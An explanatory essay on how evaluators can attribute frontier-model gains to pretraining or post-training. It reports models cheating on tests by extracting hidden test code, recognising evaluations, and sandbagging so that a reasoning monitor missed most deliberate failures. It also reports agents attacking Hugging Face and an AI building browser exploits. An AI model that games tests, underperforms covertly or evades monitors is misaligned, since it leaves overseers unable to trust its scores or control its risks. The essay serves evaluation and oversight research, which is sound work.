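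tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates the benefit of pretraining compute from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, assuming Meta's methods changed little in that time. By that estimate, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as expected from its roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute. GPT-4.5's results therefore don't support some commentators' conclusion that scaling had stopped working. More pretraining still helped, but OpenAI found a cheaper way to get a larger gain.

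As a rough illustration, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The methods behind reasoning models could then have achieved the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Because post-training spending stays the same, the saving comes entirely from better post-training methods. In practice, OpenAI also scaled up its post-training. Epoch AI bases the tenfold saving on pretraining on limited data and expects it to vary between benchmarks.

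If the compute estimate is right, a larger training run can't explain GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5. As long as extra compute doesn't make a model worse, the other changes must have contributed at least as much as GPT-5's full lead. For example, if GPT-5 leads by 20 points on some test and its smaller training run lowered its score by 5 points, the other changes must have raised its score by 25 points.

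But "everything else" includes more than post-training. OpenAI may have used better pretraining data or a better architecture, and GPT-5 can think for much longer before it answers. Larger models may also have generated some of its training data. Epoch AI notes that it is unclear whether a large model's compute should count towards a smaller model trained on its output. The estimate also leaves out the compute used for experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

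The most informative model would have been GPT-4.5 with GPT-5's post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't make one for release because adapting the new methods to such a large model would have taken too much time and too many experiments. Without that model, outsiders can't tell whether the larger base model would have made the same post-training more effective. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, so the comparison is weak evidence of where Astra's gains came from. And because developers train heavily for coding, GPT-5's lead in coding may be little evidence of how the two models would compare on unfamiliar tasks.

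## Carrying out the test before release

A developer that wants a controlled comparison before a release has to plan for it while the new model is still training, because it must save the right checkpoints and keep the old post-training recipe working.

### The full protocol

The developer and the evaluator would work through these steps in order:

1. They write down the question, the unit of measurement and the decision that depends on the answer.
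2. The developer supplies the old and new base models, checkpoints from mid-training and reinforcement learning, and versions without training to refuse requests.
3. The evaluator freezes the suite of unfamiliar tasks, the scoring program and the rules on cheating.
4. The evaluator develops prompts and a harness on separate tasks, with equal effort for every model.
5. All four models in the grid attempt the suite at several token budgets, with at least four attempts per task.
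6. The evaluator gives every model the same practice and repeats the test.
7. Both base models attempt a set of tasks, chosen in advance, at least 128 times each.
8. The evaluator searches the transcripts for refusals, cheating and signs that a model recognised the test, and scores the results again under each rule.
9. The evaluator publishes every score, before and after each correction.

With 200 tasks and four attempts at each, the grid takes 3,200 runs per token budget. Sampling two base models 128 times on each of only 50 tasks takes another 12,800. An evaluator short of time could therefore limit repeated sampling to the tasks that matter most for safety.

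The decision rule should specify how to handle uncertain results before the developer sees the score. Suppose the developer agrees to repeat its safety tests after every major post-training update if the new post-training adds 10 points or more to either base model's score. Under the assumptions used earlier for the grid, the standard error of that difference is about 2.9 points. If the evaluator measures a gain of 7 points, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 13, so the developer has to repeat the tests if the rule uses the top of the interval but not if it uses the estimate. The top of the interval is the more cautious choice for a safety decision.

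The evaluator should also report a range for each stage's contribution. In the invented grid, that would be 25 to 47 points for post-training and 15 to 37 for pretraining, depending on which stage is changed first. If practice or a different token budget changes those figures, the evaluator should report both sets.

### Which versions developers test

Developers release most new models with a system card, a document that describes the model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results for the release version, near-final versions and a "helpful-only" version, which answers requests that the public model refuses. Its capability assessment gives no scores for the pretrained base model. Another table in the card has rows labelled "Base Model", but they refer to Astra without an extra policy in its instructions.

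OpenAI tracked a few properties during reinforcement learning and found that Astra's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning rose, which hadn't happened in the same way with earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward particular kinds of reasoning, and quite confident that the architecture wasn't responsible, but it is still looking for the cause. A series of checkpoints can therefore show when a property appeared without explaining why.

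Anthropic also tests several versions of a model. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company looked for deliberate underperformance in partly trained, final and helpful-only snapshots of that model, and reviewed cases where scores fell from one checkpoint to the next. These snapshots come from different points in one model's training, so they can help show when a gain appeared, but they can't replace the two mixed models in the grid.

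### What outside evaluators see

Outside evaluators usually get less than this, and get it late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, it received early checkpoints on 24 and 26 January 2026, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran out of time to test how easily people could monitor Astra during long tasks.

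METR (2026) had unusually good access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual refusals, the models' unedited reasoning, a guide to its Codex harness and answers to a risk questionnaire. That list doesn't include the base model, although METR had been able to test one in its GPT-4 study. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

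In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. It isn't clear from these promises whether the evaluators may query base models, see how much compute was used in training, or ask for a mixed model. They would need all three to attribute a gain to training scale or post-training.

Earlier projects suggest what such evaluators might do. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside researchers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to confidential information, and more control over what it published, than in its previous evaluations. These projects examined the risks of AI agents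 inside the companies, and even excellent access for that purpose might not let an evaluator determine which stage of training produced a gain.

### A version for the finished model and a few weeks

An evaluator with access only to the finished model can still do useful work in three weeks if the previous release is available for comparison. The task suite has to exist beforehand, because writing and checking unfamiliar tasks would take the whole three weeks.

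In the first week, the evaluator tunes prompts for both releases on separate tasks and checks that the harness doesn't remove anything either model relies on. In the second week, the evaluator runs both releases on the suite at several token budgets, along with a matched set of familiar tasks. In the third, the evaluator reads transcripts, applies the different scoring rules and repeats any test in which many attempts ran out of tokens.

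The test can establish how much better the new model is at unfamiliar tasks with equal budgets. It can also show how much of that gain disappears with less thinking time or in another harness, and whether the model improved more on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones.

The evaluator can no longer divide the gain between pretraining and post-training, or say whether more compute or better methods caused it. Without the base model, the evaluator also can't tell whether post-training created an ability or made rare successes reliable. And the test doesn't estimate how much the new post-training would improve performance if applied to the old weights.

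The evaluator can make some of these claims again if the developer answers a few questions. If the developer confirms that both releases use the same base model, and the evaluator has held the harness and budget fixed, the gain must come from later training. If the base models differ, comparing their losses on the same held-out text would at least show whether the newer one predicts text better.

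### Refusals

A model's behavior can distort the comparison even when every setting is equal, most simply when the model refuses to answer. OpenAI tested Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats. Astra scored 63.33%, below the experts' 80%, but it scored 90.00% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct.

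If those figures come from a single attempt at each question, Astra answered 38 correctly, got 6 wrong and refused 16. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, uses a different correction that leaves out refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. This method assumes that the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the rest, but they may be harder.

Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper limit, but it can create a false gain between versions. Suppose two models would each get 60% of questions right if they answered everything. The older one does answer everything, but the newer one refuses 30% of questions regardless of whether it knows the answer. The newer model then scores 42% if refusals count as wrong and 72% if they count as correct, so it looks either 18 points worse or 12 points better than the older one, even though they know the same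 amount. OpenAI found that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some biology tests, and attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training.

A version without refusals avoids this problem but may differ from the release in other ways. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35. On a test of which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. The differences are small and go in opposite directions, as we'd expect from ordinary variation. In a grid, the developer should leave refusal training out of all four models, since comparing a helpful-only new model with an ordinary old one would count the absence of refusals as a gain.

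### Cheating

Some models raise their scores by exploiting the test. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In some attempts, the model obtained information about a task's hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR was measuring Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts cheating as failure, and the estimate depended almost entirely on whether it did so.

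| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The first figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the last is at least 24 times the first. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

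The same choice can determine how much of the gain evaluators attribute to post-training. Here are invented results for 100 attempts by two models built on the same base model.

| | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old post-training | 40 | 5 | 55 |
| New post-training | 45 | 30 | 25 |

The gain is 5 points if cheating counts as failure, 30 if it counts as success, and 22 if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut, so 5 points may be too low. The best remedy is to remove the shortcut from the test and rerun all the models. Until then, the evaluator should publish the gain under all three rules.

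METR suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat. Every model should therefore get the same explicit rules about what it may do.

Flaws in a test can also affect only some checkpoints. In one test, models had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, but the name of a software setting revealed that exactly one was correct. OpenAI found that some interim checkpoints had inferred this, and it is now retiring the test. Astra itself scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for Sol. Astra's helpful-only version also scored 0.0%, so refusals are unlikely to explain the lower score.

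### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of responses in which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. If this awareness changes the model's behaviour, a difference between early and late checkpoints may partly reflect how each responds to being tested.

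More recent models show the same problem. OpenAI had Sol and Astra continue 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, while another model simulated the results of their actions. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records. In Apollo's tests, Astra's rate reached 50.6% at the highest effort setting. Given this level of awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

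OpenAI also compared the models after leaving out the tasks in which either one mentioned a test. Astra then had about 57% fewer serious incidents than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. This makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the difference, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined models' tendency to distinguish tests from real use and their ability to do so. An evaluator comparing versions should also measure both.

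In November 2026, METR researchers Girit, Hariharan and Shor looked at whether models can also tell what a test is for. As summarised in METR's *Notes*, they had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model with this ability could behave well in alignment tests while working normally in capability tests, though having the ability doesn't mean that it does so. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model behaves the same way in both.

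### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse than it could. OpenAI instructed Sol and Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then told them to avoid detection as well. A second model that monitored their reasoning caught nearly all the questions Sol had deliberately failed, but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

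These models were following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that Astra underperformed in its other tests, but it does show how large the error could be. A 16-point drop in the new release's score could hide a real gain of the same size. If only the post-trained version underperformed, an evaluator would conclude that post-training had achieved very little.

Comparing checkpoints gives some protection against underperformance, because a sudden unexplained drop in scores would stand out. An unusually large improvement after brief practice on similar tasks might also stand out. Neither check would catch a model that underperformed by a similar amount at every checkpoint and continued to do so after practice.

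### When to test

If an evaluator finds that the base model already has a dangerous ability, even if it succeeds only rarely, the developer should protect the weights as soon as pretraining ends, because waiting for the finished product would leave them exposed for months. If the ability comes mostly from reinforcement learning, an early test of the base model could be falsely reassuring, so the developer should test at intervals during that stage.

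Starting at release is late in either case. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while working on difficult test problems. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them.

### How much margin to leave

A safety test should allow for later improvements to the model. METR distinguishes improvements the developer makes before the next evaluation from those made by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights. The grid helps estimate both because it shows how much post-training has recently improved a fixed base model.

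In the invented grid, the new post-training raised the new base model's score from 20% to 67%, or 2.1 units of log-odds. Suppose the developer would need stronger safeguards at 80%. The release scores below that, but another improvement half as large in log-odds would take it to 85%, and one of the same size would take it to 94%. The calculation uses log-odds because adding another 47 percentage points would give an impossible score of 114%.

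Assuming the last gain will repeat gives only a rough estimate. METR's attempts to improve GPT-4 added far less than OpenAI's post-training had, and METR tentatively concluded that a competently trained model is hard to improve dramatically. But someone with the weights could do more than METR could through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so the margin should be larger for theft than for ordinary customers.

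The evaluator can also measure part of the margin directly by fine-tuning the model. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, recognised this when it tested GPT-4 before release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a passage saying that a reliable judgment would require testing the final version and having the evaluators do their own fine-tuning.

### When an update needs a new evaluation

Developers often keep improving a model after outside testing ends. *Scope of testing*, a section of OpenAI's system card for o1, explains that the company applied earlier safety results to later versions because the changes were incremental and the base model was the same. Reusing results this way is reasonable if the changes mainly helped the model follow instructions and formats. An unchanged base model isn't enough to justify it, since GPT-4's score on METR's tasks rose from 5% to 30% without a change of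 base model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a different argument. It compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed and considers at least as capable overall. This saves work, but Opus 5, the smaller model, could still be more dangerous in one area, for example if its post-training concentrated on software exploits.

A better trigger for a full evaluation is the measured effect of the update. The developer could keep a small private test suite, run it after every change, and do a full evaluation if any dangerous ability rises by more than an agreed amount. The developer should compare each version with the last one that had a full evaluation. Otherwise, five updates that each added 4 points could all pass as minor while adding 20 points in total.

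Such checks have to be quick. According to one commentary on OpenAI's system card for Astra, the company can do most of the training for Astra's successor, GPT-6.1, within a week. If so, an outside evaluation that takes three weeks could be out of date before it ends.

### Where the cause makes no difference

Some decisions depend only on what the finished system does. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and its August 2026 Risk Report attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Knowing which stage of training made the models capable of causing these incidents wouldn't have made them less worrying.

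Astra's cybersecurity results are an even clearer case. OpenAI gave the model a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools, and told its experts not to help. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown vulnerabilities and built a working attack against a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI needed to restrict access, monitor the model and protect its weights whether those abilities came from a larger pretraining run or from better reinforcement learning.
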